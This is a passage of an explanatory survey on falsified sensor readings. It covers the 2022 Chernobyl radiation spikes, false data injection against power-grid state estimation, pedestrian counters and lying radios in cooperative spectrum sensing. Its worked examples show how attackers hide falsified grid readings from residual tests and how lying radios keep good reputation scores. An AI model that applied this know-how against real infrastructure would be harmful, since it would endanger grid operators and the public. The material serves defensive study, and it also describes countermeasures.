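Missing reports alone are weak evidence, because SaveEcoBot did not capture every report. But its archive contains real spikes from November 2020, when technicians exposed detectors to a radioactive source to check their calibration. One detector recorded 124 µSv/h and kept reporting every few minutes, as it should in an emergency.

The power plant has a separate network of monitoring stations, some very close to Ecocentre's, and they recorded nothing abnormal while Ecocentre's readings spiked. This is strong evidence against a real rise in radiation and suggests that the fault lay in Ecocentre's system, but it cannot show whether the base station or the server was to blame.

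Reversemode also found that Ecocentre's official report listed 3.46 µSv/h for the Yanov Station detector, but the map never showed more than about 0.6. The discrepancy may come from a clerical error, or the report and the map may have drawn on different data.

The simultaneous spikes are the most striking part of the case, but whether they were simultaneous depends on the source of the timestamps. Reversemode argues that each timestamp comes from the detector's own clock. If the server or the website assigned the timestamps instead, readings that arrived separately could appear simultaneous. That would weaken the argument based on batches, but it would not explain the high values.

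An ordinary software fault is harder to rule out. France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, spoke of a technical malfunction, and the system had malfunctioned before. From December 2020, the map showed the same values for two detectors, Chapaievka and Kvartal, in all but two of more than 8,300 readings over about 14 months. One difference came during the spikes, when one detector showed 7.407 µSv/h at 09:20 and the other 7.410 at 10:40. Reversemode takes this as a sign that software generated the values. It could equally mean that a system with a long-standing configuration error behaved strangely under stress.

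Fabrication has an advantage over the other two explanations because a forger could produce almost any pattern of readings, but this also means the theory predicts very little. It still seems the best of the three, mainly because the others fail. However, Reversemode found no malicious software, and nobody has examined the server.

There is even less evidence about who would have done it, and Reversemode does not name a culprit. Zetter notes that both Russia and Ukraine had access and conceivable motives. Russia was claiming that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb at Chernobyl, and high readings might have seemed to support this. Ukraine might have wanted to alarm Western governments or influence Russian troop movements. Zetter presents both explanations as speculation, and the readings do not make either more likely than the other.

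### The evidence that could have decided it

Each detector stored its own record of those two days. If the spikes were in that record, something had happened at the detector; otherwise, the error arose later, in the radio link or on the server. Wood and colleagues called for researchers to recover these logs and compare them with readings from the old cable-connected detectors.

The memory holds 12,800 records and then overwrites the oldest. At one record an hour, it takes 533 days to fill, so the readings from 24 February 2022 would have survived until about August 2023. In alarm mode, at one record every two minutes, it fills in less than 18 days, so a long alarm could have erased those readings much sooner. The survey team worked at the right places in the second half of 2022, when many of the records probably still existed. Reversemode knows of no attempt to read the records, and it is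 now too late to do so.

Fourteen of the network's stations drew air through filters, and eight of these reported spikes. A laboratory could have tested the dust theory directly by measuring the caesium on the filters from those eight stations, but a clean filter would not have shown whether interference or fabrication caused the spikes. Staff normally collected the filters every few days, but they apparently could not during the occupation, and landmines made the work dangerous afterwards. Zetter could not establish whether anyone had collected them since.

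Only the server's disks might have settled which of the two remaining explanations is right, by showing whether the high values arrived from the base station or a program wrote them into the database. Ukrainian officials report that Russian soldiers took the server, or at least its hard drives, but could not tell Zetter when. The theft is weak evidence of a cover-up, because the soldiers took drives from many other computers.

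The State Agency that oversees Ecocentre told Zetter in 2023 that it would consider an investigation only after the war. No finding published since the 2024 Reversemode article appears to have settled the cause of the spikes. The 2026 interview in RBC-Ukraine describes the network's hourly and emergency modes but does not mention the spikes.

### Keeping copies the server cannot change

The median of 66 reports can withstand 32 false ones, but it offers little protection if an attacker can falsify them all at once. The Chernobyl server was a single point of failure, a component whose failure can corrupt or stop the whole system. Anyone who controlled it could falsify the readings from all 66 detectors.

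Comparing neighbouring detectors helped outsiders see that something was wrong, because the false pattern was crude. Someone who controls every reading can invent a plausible plume, with high values near the plant and lower ones downwind. Such a plume would pass the neighbour checks that would have caught the Paris thermometer.

Copies of the published data do not solve this problem. SaveEcoBot's readings matched those on Ecocentre's website, but the match showed only that SaveEcoBot had copied the map correctly. The power plant's network was far more useful because its readings were transmitted by a separate route, but few people outside the field knew it existed.

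A second receiver would probably have been the cheapest protection. The detectors' radio has a range of up to 100 km, so another organisation could have recorded the same transmissions from outside the zone without altering the detectors. If a spike appeared only in Ecocentre's copy, investigators would suspect its base station or server. If it appeared in both copies, they would check the detectors or look for a false transmitter. Wood and colleagues recommend mixing wired and wireless detectors, which also protects against jamming, but only if the two kinds report to different servers. Signed reports would prevent anyone from fabricating readings at the server, though they could still withhold genuine ones.

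The Chernobyl detectors kept a log, but nobody read it in time for it to be useful. Detector logs need protection from routine overwriting. A detector could copy its log entries from the hours around any alarm into a reserved part of its memory, and the operator could assign a named team to collect that copy before a fixed date.

Public maps also need a clear warning, since people act on them before any investigation can start. Reversemode's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear* (2025) reports that the organisers of a false radiation scare in December 2024 used a dosimeter manufacturer's live map to support their story. SaveEcoBot's *Radiological Situation in the Chornobyl Exclusion Zone* now warns visitors that its data is published without verification and that a raised reading on its map cannot be the sole source of information about radiation levels.

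## Falsified meter readings in power grid monitoring

A power grid operator can check its instruments more strictly than Météo-France or Ecocentre could, because the laws of electricity relate the readings to one another. If a meter on one line reports too much power, its reading normally contradicts those of other meters, and control centres have long used such contradictions to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can avoid these contradictions by falsifying several readings together.

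### Estimating the state of a grid

A transmission grid consists of power lines that meet at buses, the points where power stations feed electricity in and towns or factories take it out. Meters measure the power on the lines and at the buses and report to a control centre, which acts as the fusion centre. Its staff need to know, for example, whether the other lines could carry the extra power if one failed. Every meter has some error, so the centre first runs a calculation called state estimation rather than relying on the raw readings.

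The state is a list of numbers that together determine every flow in the grid. Engineers often simplify the physics to a linear model, the DC model, in which the state consists of one voltage angle per bus. The angle shows how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. In this model,

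z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown angles and e lists the meter errors. H is a table of numbers with one row per meter. It depends only on which lines are connected and on their reactances.

A grid has more meters than unknown angles, and every meter errs a little, so no set of angles fits all the readings exactly. The centre therefore uses the least-squares estimate x̂, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values that the model predicts. A table of weights, W, gives accurate meters more influence:

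x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The residual is z − Hx̂. The centre computes its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and raises an alarm if the norm exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the operator can calculate the τ that gives a chosen rate of false alarms. After an alarm, operators commonly discard the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected error and rerun the estimate.

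### A grid with three buses

Suppose three lines, each with a reactance of 1, connect three buses in a triangle, and each line has one meter. Bus 1 is a power station and bus 3 is a town. The flows are P12 = 0.10, P13 = 0.20 and P23 = 0.10, in units of 100 megawatts, so the station sends the town 20 megawatts directly and 10 through bus 2. If the angle at bus 1 is zero, the angles at buses 2 and 3 are −0.10 and −0.20. Because each flow is the difference between two angles, P12 + P23 equals P13 however much power each bus uses.

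An attacker who raises only P12 by 0.05 breaks this relation. The least-squares estimate spreads the mismatch evenly and puts the flows at 0.133, 0.217 and 0.083. Each reading is 0.017 away from its estimate, and the residual norm is 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. If each meter has a typical error of 0.01 and the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of checks, τ is about 0.020, and the test detects this attack about 82% of the time. But it can't show which reading is false, because all three residuals are the same size.

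The attacker does better by changing two readings.

| Change | P12 | P13 | P23 | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P12 up by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| P12 up and P23 down by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| P13 and P23 up by 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| P12 and P13 up by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

With the P12 reading raised and the P23 reading lowered, the readings are fully consistent with each other. The operator concludes that bus 2 uses 10 megawatts when it uses none, and that the town uses 25 megawatts when it uses 30.

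### Why the residual does not change

The same trick works in a grid of any size. The attacker chooses a false shift c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. Since the least-squares formula is linear, the new estimate is the old one plus whatever the formula gives for Hc alone, which is (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = c. The new estimate is therefore x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

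The residual stays the same, so no test that uses only the residual can detect the change, whatever its threshold. In the triangle, lowering the angle at bus 2 by 0.05 gives exactly the changes +0.05, 0 and −0.05. The attacker reports what untampered meters would show if the grid were in a different state.

Before 2009, engineers had developed methods for finding several related errors at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that all these methods start with the same residual test, so an attack that passes it never triggers the search. In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) add that an attacker need not match Hc exactly. The threshold allows for meter noise, so a small mismatch can go undetected, which gives the attacker slightly more freedom.

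*From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in a linear model with meters only on the lines, the test checks one relation for each independent loop of lines and nothing else. The triangle has one loop, which gives P12 + P23 = P13. The 118-bus system, a standard sample grid in research, has 186 lines and 69 independent loops, which leaves 117 independent ways to change the readings without affecting the residual.

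With only line-flow meters, the reading for a line outside every loop, such as the only line to a remote town, can't be checked against other readings. An attacker could report any flow on that line by falsifying a single meter. Meters that measure the power entering or leaving each bus add further relations between readings, which makes false readings harder to hide.

### How many meters the attacker needs

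The attacker needs a nonzero shift c for which Hc is zero at every meter the attacker does not control. If there are fewer than n of those meters, such a shift always exists, because there are fewer conditions than unknowns. Controlling any m − n + 1 meters is therefore enough. That is any two of the three meters in the triangle, or any 824 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus sample grid, which has 299 unknown angles.

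An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer. In simulations on that grid, Liu and colleagues could usually set the angle of one chosen bus to a specific false value with 10 meters. The grid has 411 lines, according to *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), so one meter at each bus and one at each end of every line would make 300 + 822 = 1,122 meters. Changing the angle of a bus with three lines would then affect six line meters, the meter at that bus and those at its three neighbours, which makes the figure of 10 plausible. The number depends on the connections around the target bus, so a larger grid does not necessarily make the attack harder.

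Liu and colleagues describe several practical limits on the attack. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centre. The meters are often in guarded substations, so the attacker must get inside or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. Experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it. In 2009, Liu and colleagues warned of large blackouts, but in the 2011 version they wrote that the harm depends on how the control centre uses the false estimate and called for more research. The later wording seems better supported, since the simulations tested whether false readings get past the alarm, not what operators would do next.

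### Nonlinear grids

The AC model describes a grid more accurately by replacing Hx with a nonlinear function h(x) and including the voltage magnitude at each bus in the state, as well as the angle. The attacker now adds a = h(xₐ) − h(x̂) to the readings z, where x̂ is the estimate from the unaltered readings and xₐ is the false state. The residual at xₐ is z + a − h(xₐ) = z − h(x̂), the same as the residual at x̂ before the attack. The centre chooses the state with the smallest residual norm, so the attack cannot increase that norm.

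The nonlinear attack is harder to carry out. In the linear model, the same Hc works in any grid state, but h(xₐ) − h(x̂) depends on the current state, which the attacker must know at least for the part of the grid under attack.

Some attack goals are also impossible to achieve. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility* (Iranpour and Narimani, 2025) studies an attacker who can falsify meters only within one zone of the 118-bus system and wants one line to appear 20% more heavily loaded. It replaces the nonlinear equations with looser ones that keep every solution to the originals and allow additional ones. If the looser equations have no solution, the originals have none either, so the attack is impossible.

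The looser equations had no solution for one zone of seven buses. They had one for a zone of 11 buses, which suggests that the attack is possible there but does not prove it, because the solution might not satisfy the original equations. In a different zone of seven buses, the looser equations allowed a 20% increase but not a doubling. An operator could use this method to show that certain attacks are impossible, which a residual test cannot do.

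False readings can pass a residual test even when the grid model is nonlinear. Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that a residual test measures how far the readings are from the set of readings the grid could physically produce. False readings that stay close to that set pass the test, however the attacker found them.

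### Attackers who do not know the grid

Xiao and Weng also simulated an attacker who lacked the grid's layout and line data and had only 1,440 past sets of readings and the general form of the power equations. On AC grids with 14 to 200 buses, the false readings set off the standard alarm at no more than its normal false-alarm rate. The attack altered readings across the whole grid, so it required access to far more than 10 meters. Past readings may be easier to obtain than grid plans, since operators increasingly send measurement data to outside companies for analysis.

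Li and colleagues found that, in the linear model, an attacker who wants to find every undetectable change must learn the loops of the grid and the relative reactances of the lines in them, but not the absolute reactances or anything about lines outside the loops. In the 118-bus system, a method that used only 186 past sets of readings recovered more than 99% of this structure when the noise was about 6% or less, and about 91% when it was 10%. For the AC model, Li and colleagues succeeded only when the attacker also knew the layout, and it is not yet known whether readings alone are enough. Xiao and Weng's attacker needed to find only some undetectable changes, so the two results are consistent.

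A more realistic attacker controls only part of the network. Islam and colleagues used the nonlinear model to simulate the 300-bus system, with measuring devices at 87 buses and a year of hourly demand data from PJM, a US grid operator. The attacker had no model of the grid and controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the devices. On average, 83% of the false readings passed the standard residual test. The resulting errors in the estimated demand at individual buses added up to 22% of total demand, enough to mislead an operator about which lines were close to overload.

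An attack that evades 83% of checks is serious, but it is far from undetectable. At one check per hour, the test would raise about four alarms a day during such an attack, compared with about 1.2 for unaltered readings at a 5% false-alarm rate. An operator who counted alarms over a few days would probably notice the increase, but one who treated each alarm separately might dismiss them all as noise.

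These results weaken the first of the 2011 caveats. Keeping the grid's layout secret slows an attacker down but does not stop one who has collected enough past readings. The need to alter many readings at once remains the bigger obstacle.

### Real intrusions

Papers on these attacks often cite real intrusions to show that the threat is practical. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, a 2018 intrusion into US grid networks and a coordinated 2022 attack on US energy companies. Xiao and Weng mention two pieces of malware: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Triton, which targeted the safety controllers of an industrial plant.

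These incidents are evidence that intruders can reach industrial control systems, but not that they can falsify readings to fit a model of a grid. In Ukraine, the attackers took over operators' computers and cut off the power by opening circuit breakers, so they did not need to deceive a state estimator. Stuxnet is a closer parallel because it showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings, but its target was not a grid. An intruder who can open breakers has little reason to falsify readings, which is harder, unless the aim is to cause damage or make a profit without revealing the intrusion.

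If someone used the method, the residuals would look normal, and operators might blame a wrong decision on a poor demand forecast. Public incident reports are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### Protecting some of the meters

The most direct defence is to make certain readings impossible to falsify by locking sites, using tamper-resistant meters and signing messages. In the triangle, protecting one meter is not enough, because the attacker can change the other two readings and keep the residual at zero, as the table above shows. If P12 is protected, the attacker raises P13 and P23 together. If P13 is protected, the attacker raises P12 and lowers P23. If P23 is protected, the attacker raises P12 and P13.

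Protecting P12 and P13 does work, because these two readings determine the angles at buses 2 and 3 and therefore what P23 should be. Any false value of P23 then leaves a residual. In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state, so that the only shift c that leaves all their readings unchanged is zero.

This protection still has limits because the threshold allows for noise. If the attacker raises P23 by 0.03, the residual norm is 0.017, below the threshold of 0.020, and the estimated flow on that line rises by 0.02. But the attacker can no longer cause an arbitrarily large error, and the operator can reduce the remaining error by giving the protected meters more weight.

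Larger grids need more protected meters. In the linear model, the 300-bus system needs at least 299, more than a quarter of its total, and they must be chosen correctly. Operators would probably protect whole substations instead of single meters, which makes the task more manageable. Islam and colleagues placed devices that measure voltage angles directly at 87 sites, so that every bus either has one or is next to a bus that has one. In principle, protecting those sites would be enough to determine the whole state. That is still a lot of sites to protect, and a flaw in the devices' shared software could undo the protection.

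Partial protection also helps, because it forces the attacker to find another combination of meters, which may be larger or out of reach. Li and colleagues also suggest withholding some line readings from outsiders so that they cannot reconstruct the loops from the rest. This takes little effort, but it does not stop an insider or someone who has already copied the data.

### Changing the lines

A moving target defence makes the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. The operator can use special equipment to change the reactance of some lines at times outsiders cannot predict. The control centre updates H, but the attacker still calculates Hc from the old values.

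Suppose the operator of the triangle raises the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.2. The loop relation becomes 1.2 × P12 + P23 = P13. An attacker who still adds 0.05 to P12 and subtracts 0.05 from P23 now leaves a residual norm of 0.005, below the threshold of 0.020. The residual reaches the threshold only when the false change is about 0.18, nearly twice the true flow on the line. A moderate change to one line therefore exposes only large attacks at first. If the attack continues, averaging 30 independent sets of readings cuts the typical noise to about 0.002, which makes a constant residual of 0.005 fairly clear.

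Li and colleagues prove that a moving target defence helps only if it changes the relations around the loops. If the operator raises all three reactances by 20%, the loop relation stays the same and the old attack still works perfectly. Changing a line outside every loop doesn't help either.

The defence also changes the real flows. With the new reactance, the direct line to the town carries 20.6 megawatts instead of 20. If that line was already at its limit, the operator would have to rearrange generation, which might cost more. The attacker can also learn the new settings from new readings. Li and colleagues used 186 sets of readings for the 118-bus grid, or about three hours of data for a centre that takes one set a minute. The operator would have to change the settings more often than every three hours or prevent the readings from leaking.

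*Moving Target Defense-Based Event-Triggered Attack Detection and State Estimation in WSN* (2026) proposes a moving target defense for wireless sensor networks that does not change the physical system. It links the real system to an artificial one whose parameters keep changing according to a secret random seed. False data that fits the real system also disturbs the artificial one, and an attacker without the seed cannot hide the disturbance. The method was tested in a simulated sensor network, which does not show how well it would work in a power grid. The method also requires extra data from every sensor. To save bandwidth, sensors report only when their readings have changed enough, which delays detection slightly.

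### Secret test signals

Watermarking adds a small secret signal to a system and checks that the readings respond to it. A control centre might vary a generator's output by tiny random amounts and look for the same pattern in the line flows. An attacker who replays yesterday's readings would fail this check, because those readings contain yesterday's pattern.

*Moving Target Defense-Based Event-Triggered Attack Detection and State Estimation in WSN* mentions that an attacker may learn to predict the signal and that the signal can worsen the system's performance. A stronger signal is easier to detect among the noise but causes more disturbance.

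Watermarking has a more basic weakness against the attack in this section, in which the attacker adds Hc to the genuine readings. Those readings already contain the response to the secret signal, and the addition leaves it in place. Watermarking is therefore a good defence against recorded or invented readings but a poor one against small additions to real ones. The same limit applies if the meters add a secret number to each reading and the centre subtracts it.

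### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned detector can use information that the residual test doesn't, such as the usual demand at a bus on a weekday morning. In the triangle, a detector with access to past data might flag bus 2 if it normally uses no power but suddenly appears to use 10 megawatts. This makes an arbitrary shift riskier for the attacker, who now has to choose a false state that also looks normal compared with past data.

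Islam and colleagues tested ten learned detectors against eight kinds of attack. Three of the detectors also checked whether the readings obeyed the AC equations, and these missed only 11 to 14% of attacks on average. But the researchers' own new attack, one of the eight, evaded the ten detectors 84% of the time on average and the best of them 74% of the time. All ten had been trained on labelled examples of every attack, including the new one, so a lack of examples does not explain the failure.

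Another problem is that detectors that do well on known attacks can miss unfamiliar ones. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, measured this on AC grids with 14 and 118 buses. They trained three kinds of detector on the classic attack, then tested them on three attacks in which a neural network generates the false readings. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every attack without false alarms and 0 for one that catches none. All the detectors scored at least 0.96 on the classic attack. On the unfamiliar attacks, one kind scored zero in all six tests, another scored zero in four, and the third scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

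Liu, Wu and Liu also found a simple way to detect these generated readings, which is to raise an alarm for unusually small residuals as well as large ones. A neural network learns the predictable part of the data but not the random error of each meter, so its readings fit together too well. Their typical sum of squared residuals was between 4 and 44 times smaller than for genuine readings. The two-sided test caught 89 to 99% of the attacks, with false alarms in about 4% of cases without an attack. The standard test, which raises an alarm only for large residuals, caught at most 5% of the attacks. The two-sided test needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computing.

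Operators should probably adopt the two-sided test because it takes so little effort, but it covers only a narrow class of attacks. The classic attack adds Hc to real readings and keeps their natural noise, so its residual is neither too large nor too small. An attacker who fabricates readings could also try to add realistic noise, and Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt. The detection rate fell to 70–88% in further tests where meter errors were correlated or not normally distributed.

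Another approach is to look for changes in combinations of readings that normally stay almost constant. The detector in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* learns these combinations from recent data, so it does not need an exact H. On grids with 14 to 118 buses, it detected small attacks that four other learned detectors missed. Like other learned detectors, it relies on past data that an attacker may be able to poison.

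Protecting enough substations to determine the grid's whole state is the only one of these defences that limits the damage no matter how much the attacker knows. It is also likely to be the slowest and most expensive to install. The two-sided test and a count of alarms over several days are sensible measures in the meantime.

### Pedestrian counters in Melbourne

Sensor networks outside the power grid have the same weakness. Melbourne counts pedestrians with fixed sensors, and planners and economists use the counts for purposes such as estimating retail sales. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates the flow on every street from these counts. Only 1.18% of the walkable street segments in the model have a counter, whereas a power grid usually has more meters than unknowns.

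With so few counters, a false count rarely contradicts anything. Suppose 300 people an hour walk into a junction past a counter, and the other streets at the junction have none. If an attacker reports 500, the count still fits the model, because the extra 200 people could have left by one of the other streets. The attacker does not need to falsify a second counter, as they would in the triangle.

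Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tried to limit this freedom with a conservation rule. The number of people entering a junction must equal the number leaving it, apart from those who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. The model estimates these exceptions within limits and treats larger violations as suspicious. To test the rule, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the whole model and searches for the most damaging false counts that do not raise an alarm. They ran the search with and without the rule, at the same false-alarm rate.

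The rule reduced the worst damage found by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of the counters. With a network based only on distances between places instead of the street map, the reduction fell to 9%, so most of the benefit came from the layout of the streets. The search may have missed more damaging attacks, so these percentages are estimates rather than guarantees.

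A city monitoring pedestrian traffic cannot use several of the grid defences. It cannot add a secret test signal to the traffic, and it cannot practically change its street layout to mislead an attacker. Protecting the existing counters would prevent tampering with their counts but would not determine the flows on the other 98.8% of street segments. To make a decision that depends on one of those segments, the city would need to install a counter there or send someone to count.

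## Lying sensors in a radio network that votes on free channels

A false power reading or pedestrian count can be large enough to look suspicious. But in some networks each node reports only yes or no, so the fusion centre can check little beyond how many nodes agree. The most studied example is cooperative spectrum sensing, in which radios without a licence for a channel work together to detect whether the licence holder is using it.

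Regulators traditionally reserve each channel for its licence holder, but Kallas cites a 2002 report by the US communications regulator which found that holders left much of their spectrum idle. Dynamic spectrum access lets other radios use a channel while the holder isn't transmitting. They must leave when the holder returns, so they have to keep monitoring the channel. Most use an energy detector, which adds up the energy received on the channel over a short period and compares the total with a threshold. This method is simple but unreliable, because noise can push the total over the threshold and a radio behind a hill may not receive the holder's signal. Several radios in different places therefore report to a fusion centre, which makes a single decision about whether the channel is free and broadcasts it.

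Each radio can send a single bit to report whether a channel is in use (1) or free (0). Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that limited transmission power and bandwidth make one-bit reports more practical than raw measurements.

### Three ways to count the votes

Under the AND rule, the centre declares the channel in use only if every radio reports that it is. Under the OR rule, one such report is enough. The k-out-of-n rule requires such reports from at least k of the n radios, and a majority vote is one version of it.

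Suppose five radios each independently misjudge the channel 10% of the time. The table shows how often the centre misses a real transmission or raises a false alarm, first when all five radios are honest and then when one of them always sends the most harmful bit.

| Rule | Missed, all honest | Missed, one always reports "free" | False alarms, all honest | False alarms, one always reports "in use" |
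|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 41% | 100% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| OR | 0.001% | 0.01% | 41% | 100% |
| 3 out of 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |

One liar can defeat the AND rule by reporting a busy channel as free, which causes the other radios to interfere with the licence holder. It can defeat the OR rule by reporting an idle channel as in use, which keeps the other radios off it. Kallas calls radios that make false "in use" reports greedy, because they can then have the channel to themselves.

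A majority vote can tolerate one liar but not many. If two of the five radios always report "free", the centre misses 27% of transmissions, and if three do, it misses all of them. When the centre needs k of n radios to report "in use" before it declares the channel occupied, k liars can always force the result "in use", and n − k + 1 can always force "free". Lowering k to protect the licence holder makes it easier for greedy radios to drive others off the channel. With k = 2 and n = 5, two liars can do this, while it takes four to hide every transmission.

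### Why half is the limit

Let ε be the probability that a radio misjudges the channel, and α the probability that an attacker controls it. Controlled radios always flip their bit. A report is then wrong in two cases: a liar judged correctly and flipped the result, or an honest radio misjudged. The total probability is

α(1 − ε) + (1 − α)ε = ε + α(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, the probability that a report is wrong is 0.34 at α = 0.3, 0.46 at α = 0.45 and 0.5 at α = 0.5. A report that is as likely to be wrong as right gives no information, so adding more radios doesn't help. This probability is 0.5 at α = 0.5 for any value of ε.

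The vote needs many more radios well before that point. In a large network that treats each round separately, keeping the error rate as low as it would be with no liars takes about 9 times as many radios at α = 0.3 and about 160 times as many at α = 0.45.

When more than half of the radios lie, the reports are wrong more often than right. Reversing the result would correct for this, but the centre cannot detect from the reports when a reversal is needed. If 12 of 20 radios flip their bits, the centre receives the same reports as it would if the other 8 were lying and the channel were in the opposite state. Its decision rule has to assume that liars are the minority, and it gives the wrong result when they are not.

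The figure of one half assumes, among other things, that liars know only what their own radios measure. According to *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013), the earliest studies assumed that liars know the true state of the channel, which is unrealistic but gives a bound. Such liars never flip a mistaken measurement into a correct report, so with ε = 0.1 they need only 44% of the radios to make the reports useless.

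Another assumption is that each report is one bit. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) calculates that the share of lying sensors needed to blind the centre rises as each report grows from one bit to four. Longer reports use more bandwidth, which single-bit reports are meant to save.

The formula also assumes that the radios' errors are independent and that false reports are the only attack. If several honest radios are behind the same hill, they miss the same transmissions, and fewer liars can swing the vote. An attacker could instead imitate the licence holder's signal. Every honest radio would then report "in use", and no voting rule could detect the attack.

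### Scoring each radio over many rounds

The formula treats each round as if the centre had never seen the radios before. In practice the same radios usually vote again and again, and a radio that always lies leaves a pattern. Kallas describes a simple reputation score from earlier work:

1. In each of m rounds, the centre takes a provisional decision by vote.
2. It gives one point to every radio whose report matched that decision.
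3. After m rounds, it excludes the radios whose scores are below a threshold.
4. It repeats the vote for each round with the remaining radios.

If the provisional decisions are all correct and ε = 0.1, an honest radio averages 9 points in ten rounds and a radio that always flips averages 1. A threshold of 6 then separates them almost perfectly.

But the liars also vote on the provisional decisions. With 9 liars among 20 radios, the majority is wrong in about 28% of rounds, and in those rounds most honest radios lose a point while most liars gain one. After ten rounds, an honest radio averages about 7.3 points and a liar about 3.6. After only four rounds, the averages are 2.9 and 1.4, close enough that many radios could be mistaken for the wrong type. A longer record makes the scores more reliable only if the majority is right more often than wrong.

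Some schemes reduce a radio's influence instead of excluding it, because exclusion discards whatever the radio's score did not capture. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a method, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2008, that rates each radio by how consistently its reports match the final decision. Kallas explains that the rating rises by one after a match, falls by one after a mismatch, and is used to weight the radio's reports in the next decision.

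Kallas also proposes a softer score, based on how strongly all the reports together suggest that a radio changed its bit. In simulations, 46 of 100 radios were compromised, each radio misjudged the channel 20% of the time, and the centre watched for four rounds. The centre was wrong in 19.8% of rounds with the simple score and 13.8% with the softer one. This is a useful gain and needs no extra hardware, but the network would still be too unreliable for most purposes.

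### How attackers keep a good score

A lying radio can avoid exclusion by lying less often. Suppose the centre excludes any radio with fewer than 6 points out of 10, and its provisional decisions are correct. A radio that flips 30% of its bits sends a wrong report 34% of the time, but the centre excludes it in only about 23% of ten-round periods. The score still forces the attacker to give up most of the lies. If 45% of the radios lie this rarely, 21% of all reports are wrong, compared with 46% if they always lie. But an attacker who wants the channel only at certain times can save the lies for those rounds.

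A good record can also protect a radio that later starts lying. If the centre keeps a running average over each radio's whole history, a radio that behaves honestly for 1,000 rounds collects about 900 points. It can then lie 600 times in a row before its average falls below 60%. Forgetting old rounds prevents this, but it also lets a caught liar recover quickly. Kallas notes that in the weighting scheme, a few correct reports can restore a bad radio's rating.

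"Hit-and-run" attackers exploit this kind of recovery. They estimate their own suspicion level, lie while the estimate is low and report honestly when it gets too high. One defence that Kallas reviews gives a radio a penalty point each time its suspicion level crosses a limit, and bans it permanently after a set number of points. This worked well in simulations with up to three attackers, but it can ban an honest radio that had a temporary fault.

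Liars who coordinate can lower the scores of honest radios. In a network of five honest radios that each err with probability ε = 0.1 and four liars who know the channel's state and always report the opposite, the liars win the vote whenever at least one honest radio errs, which happens in 41% of rounds. Over ten rounds, a liar averages 4.1 points and an honest radio 6.9, so a centre that requires 7 points would exclude many of the honest radios. Once it has excluded two more honest radios than liars, the liars are the majority, and the honest radios then seem to deviate.

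Coordination can also spread the risk of detection among attackers. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, describe an attack from earlier research in which one leading attacker decides how often each of the others should lie, based on its current credibility. Attackers with high credibility then do most of the lying until their credibility falls.

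In networks where nodes rate one another, attackers can also send false ratings. *Reputation-Graded Wavelet-Packet Subtree Allocation for IoT Sensor Networks* (2026) defends against this by discarding the highest and lowest ratings. Suppose eight honest neighbours rate a node between 0.8 and 0.9, and two liars rate it 0. If the centre drops the three highest and three lowest ratings, the average of the remaining four must be between 0.8 and 0.9. The protection fails if more neighbours lie than the centre planned for.

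### Attacker and defender as a game

How the centre should treat suspicious radios depends on whether it expects them to lie constantly or occasionally, and the attackers can adapt to either expectation. Kallas studies this as a game in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The attackers choose how often their radios flip a bit, from half the time to always, and the centre chooses which flipping rate to assume in its calculations. Kallas looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A strategy may be a mixture, such as always flipping in some attacks and flipping half the time in others. The thesis appeared online in 2025, but the game comes from *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015).

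The centre in this game does not exclude anyone. It considers every possible sequence of channel states over m rounds and every possible set of liars, and calculates how probable the actual reports would be in each case. If a radio's reports match a given sequence in q of the m rounds, the probability of those reports is

(1 − ε)^q ε^(m − q) for an honest radio, and (1 − δ)^q δ^(m − q) for a liar,

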